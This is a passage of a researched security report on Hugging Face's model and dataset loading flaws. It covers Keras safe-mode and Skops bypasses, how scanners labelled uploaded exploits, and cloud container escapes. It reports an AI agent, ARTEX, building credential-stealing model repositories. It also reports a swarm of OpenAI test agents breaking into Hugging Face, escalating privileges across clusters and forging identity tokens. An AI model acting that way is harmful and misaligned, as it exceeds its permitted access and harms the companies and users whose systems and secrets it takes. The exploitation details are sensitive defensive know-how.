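The flaw involved kernels, small programs that speed up part of a model's calculations. Transformers can download kernels from the hub as Python packages. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* explains that the library copied every field of a model's configuration file into its own settings, including an internal one that selects a kernel. An attacker could therefore make the library download and import a package of their choice. The developers had filtered the public version of this setting but overlooked the internal one. The library never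 applied the trust_remote_code check to kernels.

Sources disagree about which versions were vulnerable. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0. Pluto Security limits the flaw to versions 4.56.0 through 5.2.x on machines with the optional kernels package. The narrower range is more convincing because Pluto Security identified the August 2025 change that introduced the flaw.

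Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of the vulnerable versions before the fix, but about 1.7 million downloads of the kernels package. The smaller number better indicates how many machines were at risk, though automated systems often download the same package many times. Pluto Security demonstrated the flaw with a test model and described no real attacks that used it.

Hugging Face fixed the flaw on 4 March 2026, ten days after Pluto Security first reported it. The new version ignores the internal setting when it appears in a configuration file and requires trust_remote_code=True for kernels from outside an official collection. The release notes mentioned only an unspecified security vulnerability in a list of kernel fixes, and the public advisory followed 81 days later. Vulnerable versions still accounted for about 23 percent of weekly downloads nearly three months after the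 fix.

Other flaws that became public in 2026 also involved the flag:

- In transformers 5.2.0, a model's configuration file could override the user's choice, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-45946 · Hugging Face · Huggingface/Transformers* (2026). The flaw affected LightGlue, an architecture that transformers supports. While loading part of the model, the library read the value of trust_remote_code from the uploader's file, even if the user had set it to False.
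- Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators, checked for custom code in one step and loaded it in another. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reports that the company Zafran Security found several ways to exploit this. In one of them, an attacker changed the repository in the roughly 0.3 seconds between the two steps. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in version 0.38.0 by moving the check to the step that loads the code.
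- Transformers versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 could save one kind of Python file to the user's disk before asking for permission, according to CERT Coordination Center's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026). Python still didn't run the file without permission, but it stayed on the disk if the user refused, and a later load might use it.

The first two flaws and the one in kernels resemble the 2025 flaw in PyTorch's weights-only mode, because in each case the user had chosen the safe option and the library still ran a stranger's code. Pluto Security concludes that people should assume loading a model can run code, whatever options they have set. This is sound advice for anyone who loads models from unknown uploaders, and they should not rely on trust_remote_code=False alone.

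### A campaign that an AI agent built

On 24 November 2026, JFrog reported malicious Hugging Face repositories that an AI agent had apparently built, uploaded and tested. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the report. The agent, ARTEX, is a tool for attacking computer systems and was running on the language model GPT-5.4. JFrog could not identify the person directing it.

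The first repository looked like a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2. Its configuration file directed the library to Python files that stole credentials, including the access token that a program uses inside a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run software together. The agent had put the same code in two pickle files and also tried to run commands through the model's chat template, which formats conversations. PyTorch's weights-only mode would have blocked the pickle files, and transformers would have blocked the template. Neither protection would have stopped the Python files if the user had set the flag.

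The code first ran 14 seconds after the upload, on the agent's own machine. It copied the agent's API key and database password to a Hugging Face repository, which is how JFrog learned so much about the operation.

Five hours later, the same account published a second model under a new name. It had no weights, so there were no pickle files for a pickle scanner to check, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Loading the model would eventually fail without weights, but the attacker's code would already have run. JFrog's finding fits what Siddiq and colleagues saw when they tried similar scanners on Python files.

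Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no stolen data from real victims. The campaign is therefore better evidence of a gap in the scanning than of harm to users.

The code also sent the data it stole to Hugging Face, by adding a file to one of the attacker's repositories. A company that blocks unknown websites might not notice, because its machines routinely contact Hugging Face. Attackers had used this method before. In April 2026, *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) described a malicious JavaScript package that stored stolen data in private Hugging Face datasets.

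### What a user can do about a model that needs code

Suppose the insurer's engineers find a promising model that loads only with trust_remote_code=True. They could refuse to use it. Fewer than 2 percent of Hugging Face repositories come with custom code, so a ban on all such models would exclude few, although one of them might be an important new model. The engineers would still need to keep their libraries up to date because of flaws like the one in kernels.

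A ban on the flag also does not cover code that people run by hand. HiddenLayer's *Malware found in trending Hugging Face repository Open-OSS/privacy-filter* (2026) describes a repository that imitated an OpenAI release and contained a malicious program called loader.py. It was among the most popular repositories on Hugging Face at the time, with more than 200,000 downloads, so popularity is poor evidence that code is safe.

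The engineers could instead wait until transformers supports the architecture. Its maintainers would then have reviewed the code, and many of the developers in the discussions wanted this. But the wait may be long, because the maintainers say in Hugging Face's *Contribute to 🤗 Transformers* that contributions from AI coding agents are overwhelming them and they can't keep up with reviews. Even officially supported code can be unsafe, as the flaw in LightGlue showed.

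Users who need a model now can read its code and pin the version they have read. Hugging Face strongly recommends pinning unless the user completely trusts the author. Reading the code may be less work than it sounds, because the figures from Siddiq and colleagues imply an average of about one and a half files per repository that can run during loading.

A reviewer would probably have caught the November campaign, which used file names such as modeling_evil.py. A more careful attacker could hide a few harmful lines in a long, complicated file. Reviewers should also look for code that downloads more files, since pinning the repository doesn't fix the versions of anything its code fetches. Bandit found 3,803 unsafe downloads from the hub in the Hugging Face repositories.

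Isolation limits the damage if the review misses something. Pluto Security recommends loading models in a container (a restricted environment for running a program) that has no credentials or outgoing network access. A container alone is not enough, because the November code looked for credentials that companies often place inside containers. For machines that have to download models, ThreatRoundup suggests allowing reads from Hugging Face but blocking writes.

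The engineers would have to keep these restrictions after testing because the uploader's code is part of the model. It runs whenever the model sorts a claim letter and can read the letter.

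## Keras safe mode, Skops and the Safe label on Hugging Face

PyTorch's weights-only mode restores a model's numbers, but the user still has to get the code for its architecture from somewhere else. Keras and Skops are meant to restore a complete model from one file while keeping malicious code out. Keras, a popular library for building neural networks, does this with a setting called safe mode. Skops saves models made with scikit-learn, a library for traditional machine-learning methods.

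Digregorio and colleagues examined the file formats that five widely used frameworks recommend. Only those of Keras and Skops combined complete models with explicit security claims. The researchers found six flaws that let a file run an attacker's code. They also uploaded their exploits to Hugging Face to test how its scanners would label them, and surveyed practitioners about how much they trusted such protections.

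### Rebuilding a model from a JSON description

A Keras model file is a ZIP archive. Its central part, config.json, describes the model's layers in JSON, a text format that holds only words, numbers, lists and labelled entries. Keras uses the description roughly as follows:

1. It reads the entry for a layer, which gives the name of a class, the Python module that contains the class, and settings such as the layer's size.
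2. It imports the module and looks up the class by name.
3. It creates the layer with the settings from the file.
4. It connects the layers by passing the output of one to the next, in the order that the file gives.

Steps 2 and 3 do the same job as the instructions in a pickle file that import a function and call it. If Keras accepts any name, an attacker can name a function that runs operating-system commands and supply its arguments where a layer's inputs would normally go. Neither JSON nor a pickle file can run by itself, but a program on the user's machine looks up the names in the file and calls whatever it finds, so a file that can name any function, with any arguments, is equivalent to code.

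A format can avoid this by limiting what a file can describe. ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, allows only a limited set of predefined operations. XGBoost, which builds one particular type of model, supplies the architecture itself, so its JSON files don't have to. However, many scikit-learn models can't be converted to ONNX, and a converted model is much harder to train further.

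Keras lets users put their own Python functions into a model as Lambda layers, and it stores the compiled functions in the model file. Safe mode, which arrived in version 2.13 and is on by default, refuses to load such functions. TensorFlow's documentation for *load_model* defines it as a choice of "whether to disallow unsafe lambda deserialization", which is much narrower than the name suggests.

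Skops, which Hugging Face introduced in 2022, also stores a JSON description in a ZIP archive. The description is a tree in which each node specifies an operation, such as creating an object or fetching one of its methods. Skops trusts some types of object by default. Before loading a model, the user requests a list of the other types in the file, reviews them and approves the ones that seem harmless. Loading fails if any are left unapproved. The Skops documentation calls this "secure persistence", but warns that the library is still in development and may have unresolved security problems.

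### Six flaws and the checks that were missing

Before the study by Digregorio and colleagues, the public vulnerability databases listed no flaws in the .keras format or safe mode, and only one in Skops. That was weak evidence of safety, because the study found that Keras had fixed at least one problem with safe mode in January 2025 without publishing an advisory. Somebody had reported the problem to a bug-bounty platform 11 months earlier, apparently without success.

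The researchers found the new flaws by reading the two libraries' source code. The table groups them by what the library failed to check.

| Missing check | Flaw | What went wrong | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which functions a file may name | Keras, CVE-2025-1550 | Keras accepted functions from any installed module as layers | Version 3.9 restricts imports to a short list of modules, mostly its own |
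| Which functions a file may name | Keras, CVE-2025-8747 and CVE-2025-9906 | Some of Keras's own functions were dangerous, including one that could turn safe mode off | Keras accepts only objects designed for saving in a model, and blocks several internal functions |
| Whether the library uses the name it checked | Skops, CVE-2025-54413 | Skops checked the stated type of an object but not what the file fetched from it | Version 0.12.0 checks the real type and shows the user what the file fetches |
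| Whether the library uses the name it checked | Skops, CVE-2025-54412 | Skops checked a full name but used only part of it to choose a function | Version 0.12.0 requires the rest of the name to be accurate |
| Whether older formats get the same protection | Keras, CVE-2025-9905 | Keras ignored safe mode when it opened files in its older HDF5 format | Version 3.11.3 applies safe mode to them |
| Whether older formats get the same protection | Skops, CVE-2025-54886 | A tool for documenting models switched to a pickle-based loader without telling the user | Version 0.13.0 requires the user's permission |

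The first fix in Keras proved inadequate once someone examined the contents of the modules it permitted. Andrey Polkovnichenko of JFrog also reported part of the second flaw, independently and at about the same time. A list of trusted modules is too coarse if some of their functions can download files or change security settings. Kellas and colleagues had a similar worry about PickleBall's list of permitted functions.

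The two Skops flaws involving misleading names are more troubling for users because Skops relies on a person to review unfamiliar types. Even a careful reviewer could approve an attack, since the list of types didn't describe what the file would do. OSV's *CVE-2025-54412* (2025) lists Skops 0.11.0 and all earlier versions as vulnerable to one of the two flaws.

More bypasses of safe mode followed in 2026. In April, OSV's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026) described how a .keras file could make Keras load a second model from outside the archive, in a format that safe mode did not check. The attacker's code would then run when somebody used the model. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3631* (2026), published in August, concerns functions that rebuild a single layer or copy a model. These functions treated safe mode as off if nobody had set it. Keras fixed this in versions 3.12.3 and 3.15.0.

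Fixes also take time to reach users. Keras 3.9.0, which contained the first fix, came out on 5 March 2025 and was the most downloaded version over the next three weeks. But Digregorio and colleagues found that the next two most downloaded versions were both from 2023, with 1.1 million and 900,000 downloads. Many of these downloads were probably automated, so the figures don't show how many people were exposed.

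### Google's answer about safe mode

Google's open-source security team handles vulnerability reports for Keras. When Digregorio and colleagues reported that Keras ignored safe mode for HDF5 files, the team closed the report as "Won't Fix (Infeasible)". The team said it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary" because the setting wasn't reliable enough. It had changed its mind while handling the previous report, which was about Keras's own functions. It advised against relying on safe mode for this level of protection and conceded that the name might be a poor choice.

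In another exchange, the team went further and wrote that a truly safe mode "isn't really possible" for this purpose in Python. It added, "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code."

Google's team also said that it didn't speak for the Keras developers, who might see things differently. When the researchers contacted them through GitHub, the developers did accept that there was a problem, and they extended safe mode to the older format. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-9905* (2025) lists the flaw as high severity.

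Originally, a user who turned on safe mode and opened an HDF5 file got neither an error nor a warning, and would reasonably have assumed that the setting was working. One could defend this behaviour because the documentation already stated that safe mode applied only to the newer format.

The two teams' positions are compatible, because Google was advising users on what to rely on and the Keras developers were deciding how their software should behave. The bypasses in 2026 support Google's judgement. The trust boundary exists under either position, and the fixes make an attack across it harder. An engineer should therefore leave safe mode on and keep Keras up to date, but also open unfamiliar models on a machine with nothing worth stealing.

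Users who set `safe_mode=True` most needed to know Google's answer, but Google gave it in private correspondence, and it became public through the researchers' paper.

### How Hugging Face labelled the exploits

A hub's scanners might catch a malicious file that a loading library would let through. Hugging Face scans files whenever someone saves a change to a repository. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, this can take up to a few minutes, and a file with no badge may not have been scanned yet or may have caused an error. At the time of the study, Hugging Face used four scanners (ClamAV, PickleScan, Protect AI's Guardian and JFrog's scanner) and showed users the most severe of the four results as the label.

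With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded an exploit for each of the six flaws they had found. They did not disguise the exploits, and the flaws had been public for several weeks. For comparison, they also uploaded Keras models with a harmless Lambda layer, a malicious Lambda layer or no Lambda layer.

ClamAV found no issue in any of the 11 files. PickleScan classified all of them as "not a pickle", although one of them was a pickle. The results therefore depended on the other two scanners.

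| Uploaded file | Protect AI | JFrog | Label shown to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras exploit, functions from any module | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Keras exploit, Keras's own functions | Suspicious | Stuck in the queue | None |
| Keras exploit, older HDF5 format | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Skops exploit, unchecked attribute | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| Skops exploit, partly checked name | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
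| Skops exploit, switch to pickle | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Harmless Lambda layer, both Keras formats | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Malicious Lambda layer, .keras format | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| No Lambda layer, both Keras formats | No issue | No issue | Safe |

Hugging Face labelled two working Skops exploits "Safe", although none of its four scanners supported the format. It combined their four empty results into a "Safe" label, when one such as "not checked" would have been accurate. Hugging Face itself had introduced the Skops format and promoted it as secure.

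Combining scanners did help in the first row, where Protect AI caught an exploit that JFrog missed. Protect AI had added a rule for this type of attack after the flaw became public, and Hugging Face cited the flaw when it announced the new rules. Most malware scanning works this way and helps only after somebody has described the attack.

Taking the most severe result also spreads false alarms. Models whose Lambda layers did nothing got the same "Unsafe" label as the malicious ones, and JFrog's report even stated that these harmless models contained malicious code. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* describes JFrog's scanner as reducing such mistakes by analysing the code it finds, but that evidently didn't work here. Protect AI did worse in this comparison, since it flagged the harmless layers as suspicious but not the malicious layer in a .keras file.

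Eleven files are enough to show that a failure is possible, but too few to estimate how often it happens. Hugging Face has also changed its scanning since then. VirusTotal (2025), which collects results from many security tools, announced in October 2025 that its results would appear on Hugging Face's file pages. Cisco reports that ClamAV can now detect malicious code in common model formats, such as PyTorch and pickle files.

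Using more scanners doesn't help if none of them can read the file format. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* lists nine file types that the company's Xray product checks for malicious code, and Skops isn't one of them. The same page warns customers that Xray may flag a model as malicious when Hugging Face doesn't, and vice versa.

### What practitioners made of the word "safe"

Digregorio and colleagues also ran a survey to find out whether names such as safe_mode affect people's judgement. They recruited participants through social media and by directly contacting people who work in machine learning, without revealing that the survey was about security. Sixty-two people completed it, and the analysis covers the 53 who had loaded or shared models before. Nine of the 53 gave cybersecurity as their main field.

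Participants saw four short scripts that load a shared model. They rated from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would be running each one, and gave reasons for any discomfort. The scripts came in pairs that differed only in one setting.

| Setting in the script | Average comfort | Worried that the model could run code |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe mode off | 4.5 | 44 of 53 (83%) |
| Keras, safe mode on | 7.8 | 8 of 53 (15%) |
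| PyTorch, weights-only mode off | 5.9 | 28 of 53 (53%) |
| PyTorch, weights-only mode on | 7.0 | 13 of 53 (25%) |

Some increase in comfort is justified because both settings block real attacks, but worry about code execution almost disappeared when safe mode was on. Eight people still worried about it, and four of them were security specialists, which leaves only four of the other 44 participants.

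Comparing Keras with PyTorch suggests that the setting's name matters. With the protection off, a malicious model can run any code in either library, yet 83 percent of participants worried about this in Keras and only 53 percent in PyTorch. Seeing "safe mode" set to "False" probably made people think of a danger that "weights only" did not. The name "safe mode" seems to have been an effective warning when the setting was off, but misleading when it was on.

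The survey is small, and its participants may not be typical of people who download models. Showing them two scripts that differ in a single word also encourages them to treat that word as important, so the effect may be weaker when someone is copying code from a model's page in a hurry. However, Digregorio and colleagues found that the difference for Keras was statistically significant.

Scanners had a similar effect. Of the 53 participants, 39 said they would feel more comfortable loading a shared model from a hub that scans its files.

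### False alarms and a scanner that looks at context

A "Safe" label can mislead people, but false warnings also do harm, because people who see many of them stop paying attention. The best evidence on this comes from pickle files, because scanners have focused on them.

Qin and colleagues collected Hugging Face's scan results for 8,859 pickle files from popular repositories. The hub had labelled 5,840 of them "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were fine-tuned YOLO models. The "unsafe" label may still be correct for files outside this sample, because Hugging Face removes malicious models when it learns of them, and an attacker's upload may never become popular enough to be included.

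The researchers then ran PickleScan on 706 harmless files, and it flagged 177 of them, about a quarter. PickleScan flags files mainly by the names of the functions they import. YOLO models import getattr, which attackers can also use, so a scanner that checks only names must either flag every YOLO model or risk missing an attack.

DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, also considers what a file does with each function. It works in three stages:

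1. It lets the normal framework find the pickle data, then steps through the instructions itself. It carries out the routine ones but only records any import, call or change that might be dangerous.
2. It discards the records that have no connection to a suspicious function, which removes almost 90 percent of the text on average.
3. It gives the rest to a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash by default, which decides whether the file is rebuilding a model or doing something else.

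DITTO classified one YOLO model file as harmless because getattr only fetched the function that runs the part of the network that detects objects. It classified another file as malicious because that file called eval, which runs text as code, on a string the uploader had supplied.

The researchers tested DITTO and three existing scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. The error rates below cover only the files each scanner could process.

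| Scanner | Files processed | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 4.21 |

Fickling's developers report almost the opposite of this apparently disastrous result. In Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), the tool caught every malicious file and correctly passed 99 percent of the clean ones. The results probably differ because the two teams tested different settings. Qin and colleagues used Fickling's default list of permitted imports, which contains little beyond Python's basic types, while Trail of Bits tested a longer list made for machine-learning files. Trail of Bits' malicious files were also artificial, made by inserting harmful code into clean models.

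The comparison may also make DITTO look better than it is. Its developers assembled the test files, and they took many of the harmless ones from cases that Hugging Face's scanners had failed to process or had labelled wrongly. The results depend heavily on the language model. DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files when it used GPT-4.1-nano in place of DeepSeek, but made no mistakes with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Most of the missed files were simple demonstrations that did no real damage.

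Even the default language model sometimes contradicted itself. In seven of DITTO's 20 false alarms over three runs, it described the file's behaviour as harmless and then classified the file as likely to be malicious.

A hypothetical example shows why the false-alarm rate matters. Qin and colleagues found 9,544 pickle files, including some that Hugging Face had not successfully scanned. Suppose that 10 of them are malicious and that both scanners catch all 10. If PickleScan flags harmless files at the rate it did in the sample of 706, it raises about 2,390 false alarms, and a reviewer must open about 240 flagged files for each malicious one. DITTO raises about 67 false alarms, so roughly one flagged file in eight is malicious. Scanning the collection one file at a time would take DITTO about 11 hours and PickleScan about half an hour, but DITTO would save reviewers far more time than the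 extra scanning takes.

These rates would change as attackers adapt to the scanners. Anyone can download and study the open-source ones, and tests on past attacks don't measure how well a scanner would handle attacks designed to evade it. DITTO has an additional weakness because its language model processes material the uploader controls. Qin and colleagues' one attempt to mislead it failed, but they acknowledge that a more sophisticated one might succeed.

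### What happens to models after a warning

A correct warning helps only if it reaches the people who use the model. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched public code on GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI had flagged. They found 3,757 of the models (22.1 percent) in 5,040 repositories.

Developers had fine-tuned 136 of the models to make 419 new ones, and 657 of the originals appeared in the code of web applications hosted on Hugging Face. One flagged model, which classifies the sentiment of a text, had more than 655,000 downloads. Its name appeared in 449 GitHub repositories, and only four of its 24 fine-tuned versions had switched to safetensors.

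A model's name in a program does not prove that anyone ran the model, let alone that an attack took place. The flagged model with the most references was a tiny model Hugging Face made for automated tests. Nguyen and colleagues describe their figures as an estimate of possible exposure.

Some of the warnings were probably also wrong. Ultralytics/YOLO11, with 100 fine-tuned versions, was among the flagged models that had the most. Qin and colleagues examined a model from the same repository and concluded that it was harmless, although three scanners had flagged it. Developers who ignored the warning about YOLO11 may have been right, whether or not they had looked into it.

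Nguyen and colleagues analysed 1,156 Python files to see how developers load flagged models. They found 553 places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way that matched the reported danger, with no safeguard. In about half of these, the loading function had no safeguard to switch on. In 48 places, the developer had explicitly allowed remote code. None of the common patterns included a check of the file's origin or hash.

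The figure of 553 overstates the carelessness, because it includes programs that don't mention a safeguard. Keras turns on safe mode by default, and recent versions of PyTorch do the same with weights-only mode. A developer who leaves these settings out is still protected if the library is up to date.

Part of the problem is that Hugging Face displays the warning on the model's web page, which a program never opens when it requests the model by name. A developer may have copied the name from a tutorial, or written the program before anyone flagged the model. Nguyen and colleagues recommend showing the warning when a program asks to download the model. Many frameworks rely on the same few download functions, so changing those would reach a large share of users. Those users would also see every false alarm, and at PickleScan's error rate, developers would soon look for a way to turn the warnings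 off.

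## Uploads opened on Hugging Face's own servers

A visitor to Hugging Face can read the first rows of a dataset in a web browser, search them, or query a model without installing anything. For this, one of the hub's own machines has to open the uploaded file. Other machines convert uploads to different formats or scan them for malware. All of this happens at crossing 2.

These processing workers need credentials because preparing a preview involves fetching the upload from storage, saving the result and recording in a database that the job is done. A worker therefore holds the hub's credentials while it processes a stranger's file.

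Companies already know the danger of this combination from build servers, which compile and test software. cloudmagazin (2026) notes that everyone expects a build server to run code, so operators limit its permissions and network access. They tend to see a data pipeline as mere data processing and leave it without those controls.

### A conversion bot and its token

Hugging Face offers a service that converts PyTorch's pickle files to safetensors, the format that stores only numbers. Anyone can enter the name of a public repository, including somebody else's. The service converts the model, and an official account, SFconvertbot, sends the result to the repository's owner as a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or reject.

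The service, which is meant to make models safer, has to open a pickle file to convert it. HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, published on 21 February 2024, showed that the service opened these files without restrictions, so a malicious model could run code inside it. That code could also read the bot's access token, which was stored in a setting available to any code in the program. HiddenLayer's researchers confirmed that their code could contact an outside server, which would have let them steal the token, but they stopped there.

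A thief with the token could have proposed changes to any public repository in the name of Hugging Face's own bot. Many owners would probably have accepted them, because nobody can review a change to millions of numbers by reading it, so owners were mostly relying on the sender's name. The bot had made 42,657 contributions by then, and Google and Microsoft had merged some of them. One of Google's image models, with 3.8 million downloads in a month, had accepted only one pull request, which came from the bot.

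HiddenLayer also built an imitation of the service and found that one user's code could alter it for later users. If the real service worked the same way, an attacker could have tampered with every model converted afterwards, or collected the tokens of users who converted private repositories. The researchers did not try this on the live service.

The conversion service ran in a Space, a container where any Hugging Face user can host an application. HiddenLayer therefore thought the main risk was to repositories and their users, not to Hugging Face's internal systems. The container kept an attacker away from those systems but couldn't protect a token already inside it.

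Trail of Bits (2023) had already audited safetensors in March 2023 and listed the conversion tool as vulnerable to arbitrary code execution. By the time of HiddenLayer's research, the tool displayed a safety warning when run from the command line, but the web version ran the same loading code without one.

HiddenLayer told Hugging Face about the problem before publishing, so that the company could shut the service down or add safeguards. HiddenLayer also advised owners to check their repositories for tampering. It argued that a sandbox was only a first step, and that untrusted code should never run in the same application that does an important job for the community. For example, one process could open the model while another held the token and sent the pull request. A restricted loader, such as PyTorch's weights-only mode, would also have helped.

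### From an uploaded model to other customers' systems

In the same year, the cloud security company Wiz investigated Hugging Face's hosted inference service, which runs models on Hugging Face's own servers and sends users the answers. Wiz's researchers copied the language model GPT-2, added code that would give them control of the machine running it, and uploaded the modified copy as a private model. When they asked Hugging Face to run the model, its servers also ran the added code.

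At the time, Hugging Face scanned pickle files but let people run even those it had marked as dangerous, because so many legitimate models used the format. That choice is defensible if the service treats every model as hostile and isolates it. The important question was how far the researchers could get from inside the container.

The container ran on a Kubernetes cluster in Amazon's cloud. Each machine in the cluster, called a node, can prove its identity with temporary credentials from a local address called the metadata service. The container could also reach this address, so the researchers were able to take on the node's identity. They used it to list the other containers in the cluster and read secrets, which could have led them to other customers' models.

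Wiz recommended a newer version of the metadata service with a hop limit, which restricts how many network steps a reply can take. With a limit of one, the reply reaches the node but not a container running on it.

The researchers also examined Spaces. Hugging Face isolated running applications well, but not the environment in which it built them. The researchers could use that build environment to overwrite the images (packaged copies) of other customers' applications, because Hugging Face kept these images in one shared registry. An attacker could have replaced an application with thousands of users without changing its source code. Wiz recommended requiring a login even for internal registries.

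According to Wiz, the two companies worked together to mitigate these problems. Hugging Face also began using Wiz's products to look for risky configurations, and arranged a penetration test to check that the fixes worked. It evidently didn't apply the metadata fix to every system, because containers that processed datasets could still get their node's credentials in July 2026.

### How datasets came to carry code

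Many datasets on Hugging Face used to come with a Python file called a loading script, which specified where Hugging Face's datasets library should find the data and how to turn it into rows. Some datasets were compressed folders of recordings, and others were text files with their own system of labels or collections spread over several websites. Loading a dataset with a script meant running the uploader's code, as does loading a model that needs trust_remote_code.

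Previews created the same problem on the hub's side. In the forum thread *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*, a Hugging Face employee explained that the company had turned off previews for datasets with scripts because some people were abusing them. Uploaders who wanted a preview had to remove the script and use a standard format that holds only data, such as CSV or Parquet.

Hugging Face withdrew loading scripts from the library in stages:

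- Version 2.16.0, from December 2023, introduced the trust_remote_code flag for datasets. Scripts still ran by default, with a warning.
- Version 2.20.0, from June 2024, ran a script only if the user had set the flag to True.
- Version 4.0.0, from July 2025, removed both the scripts and the flag.

By the middle of this period, the company's worker processes had already stopped treating scripts as trusted. In August 2024, *don't mention the script if trust_remote_code=False* (severo, 2024) corrected a confusing error message from one of these workers, which was apparently loading a dataset with that flag off.

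Version 4.0.0 broke many datasets whose owners hadn't converted them. In *Datasets 4.0.0 RuntimeError*, NelsonGc reported that GAIA, a well-known test for AI assistants, would no longer load, and one of its maintainers replied that they had no time to fix it. For a similar problem, the thread *Cannot load Conll2003* suggested switching to a converted copy of the dataset or going back to version 3.6.0 or earlier, which still supports scripts. Going back is convenient, but it restores the danger that the new version had removed.

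Without scripts, the uploader could still give a loader instructions through a configuration that lists the dataset's files and describes how to read them. As with the JSON description in a Keras model, the configuration's safety depends on which instructions the program that reads it will carry out. Hugging Face's *Releases* records that a later version of the library also added support for HDF5, a format for large scientific datasets that can refer to data in other files.

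### The intrusion of July 2026

From 9 to 13 July 2026, an intruder used malicious datasets to enter Hugging Face's internal systems. Fortune (2026) describes the intruder as a swarm of AI agents that OpenAI was running in an internal test of its models' hacking ability. Hugging Face later published a detailed timeline of the agents' actions, and *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the timeline's summary.

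Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from its own records and from logs the agents had left elsewhere. This total includes preparations on other companies' systems, so it overstates the activity inside Hugging Face. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks it down by day: 3,779 actions on 9 July, 1,135 on 10 July, 7,677 on 11 July (a Saturday), 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on the last day. Most attempts failed, but the agents were able to make a great many of them.

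#### Reading files outside the dataset

The agents first tried to make a worker fetch credentials from the cloud's metadata service. According to Elastic, a security software company, this failed because the worker would contact only addresses on an approved list. But the list applied to remote addresses, and nothing similar protected the files on the worker's disk.

An HDF5 file can refer to data stored in another file. Scientists use this feature to split very large datasets, and it is harmless when the same person controls both files. In July, the agents uploaded HDF5 files that referred to files on Hugging Face's worker. The worker read those files as though they were part of the dataset, then returned their contents through the service that displays dataset rows.

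The agents obtained the worker's source code and the secrets in its settings this way. They didn't need to run any code. Blocking the worker's outgoing connections would not have prevented the theft, because the preview service delivered the stolen data.

The HDF Group, which maintains HDF5, objects to calling this a flaw in its format. Its executive director, Heber (2026), writes that the feature worked as documented and that HDF5 ran none of the attacker's code. *HDF5 and the Hugging Face incident*, a post on the group's forum, adds that the feature has existed since version 1.0.0 and that the library has no privileges of its own, so it can read only what the program using it may read. *HDF5 was the mechanism, not the vulnerability*, also from The HDF Group, places the vulnerability in the service that processed untrusted files.

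Hugging Face chose to open strangers' HDF5 files on a machine that held secrets. However, it is easy to overlook that these files can refer to other files, and Hugging Face was not the first to miss it. CVE Reports' *CVE-2026-1669* (2026) described the same problem in Keras on 18 February, five months before the intrusion. Keras versions 3.0.0 to 3.13.1 followed such references when loading a model. According to GCVE, the contents of a private file could then end up among the model's weights and be saved with the model. If the insurer's engineers fine-tuned and republished such a model, they could publish one of their own passwords without noticing.

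A similar problem can arise in datasets that don't use HDF5. OSV's *CVE-2026-66007* (2026) concerns datasets made of ordinary folders with a separate list of file names. Up to version 5.0.0, the datasets library didn't check whether those names led outside the dataset's folder. This flaw was separate from the intrusion, though it became public shortly afterwards, on 24 July 2026.

#### Treating a configuration as code

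The second flaw was in the same loader, which passed part of a dataset's configuration through Jinja2, a template language. A template is a text with gaps that a program fills in, such as a letter with a space for the customer's name. Jinja2 can also evaluate expressions in those gaps, and if the program doesn't restrict them, an expression can access the rest of Python.

The agents put an expression in a configuration, and the worker evaluated it. This let them run commands inside a production container with the worker's privileges. The source code they had read earlier showed how the loader handled configurations, which may have helped them find this flaw.

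Hugging Face had removed Python scripts from its datasets library a year earlier, but the template still let uploaders run code on the hub's servers. There was no flag to warn anyone, because nobody had intended a configuration to contain code.

#### From one worker to several clusters

Control of a single worker would have been a much smaller incident if the worker had been properly confined. The agents instead moved outwards, mostly by using credentials they found along the way. noze reconstructs the main steps on 11 July:

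1. The worker's container could reach the metadata service, so the agents obtained the identity of the node it ran on. They used this identity to request further credentials from the cluster.
2. At 19:53 UTC, they started a new container with access to the node's entire disk, which gave them full control of the node. They went on to run containers on 11 nodes.
3. At 21:23, they used a key they had found to connect a node to the company's private network.
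4. At 22:43, they used a stolen credential that gave them administrator rights on several clusters at once.

The last step depended on an old mistake. An internal service used one credential for several clusters, and someone had accidentally given that credential the highest level of access. If it had worked on only one cluster, the agents would have been confined there, at least until they found another way out.

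The agents also found a signing key, which let them create valid identity tokens for themselves. A stolen token works only until it expires, but anyone with the key can keep making new ones. On 12 July, the agents reached a private network of 181 devices and used credentials with permission to change Hugging Face's source code.

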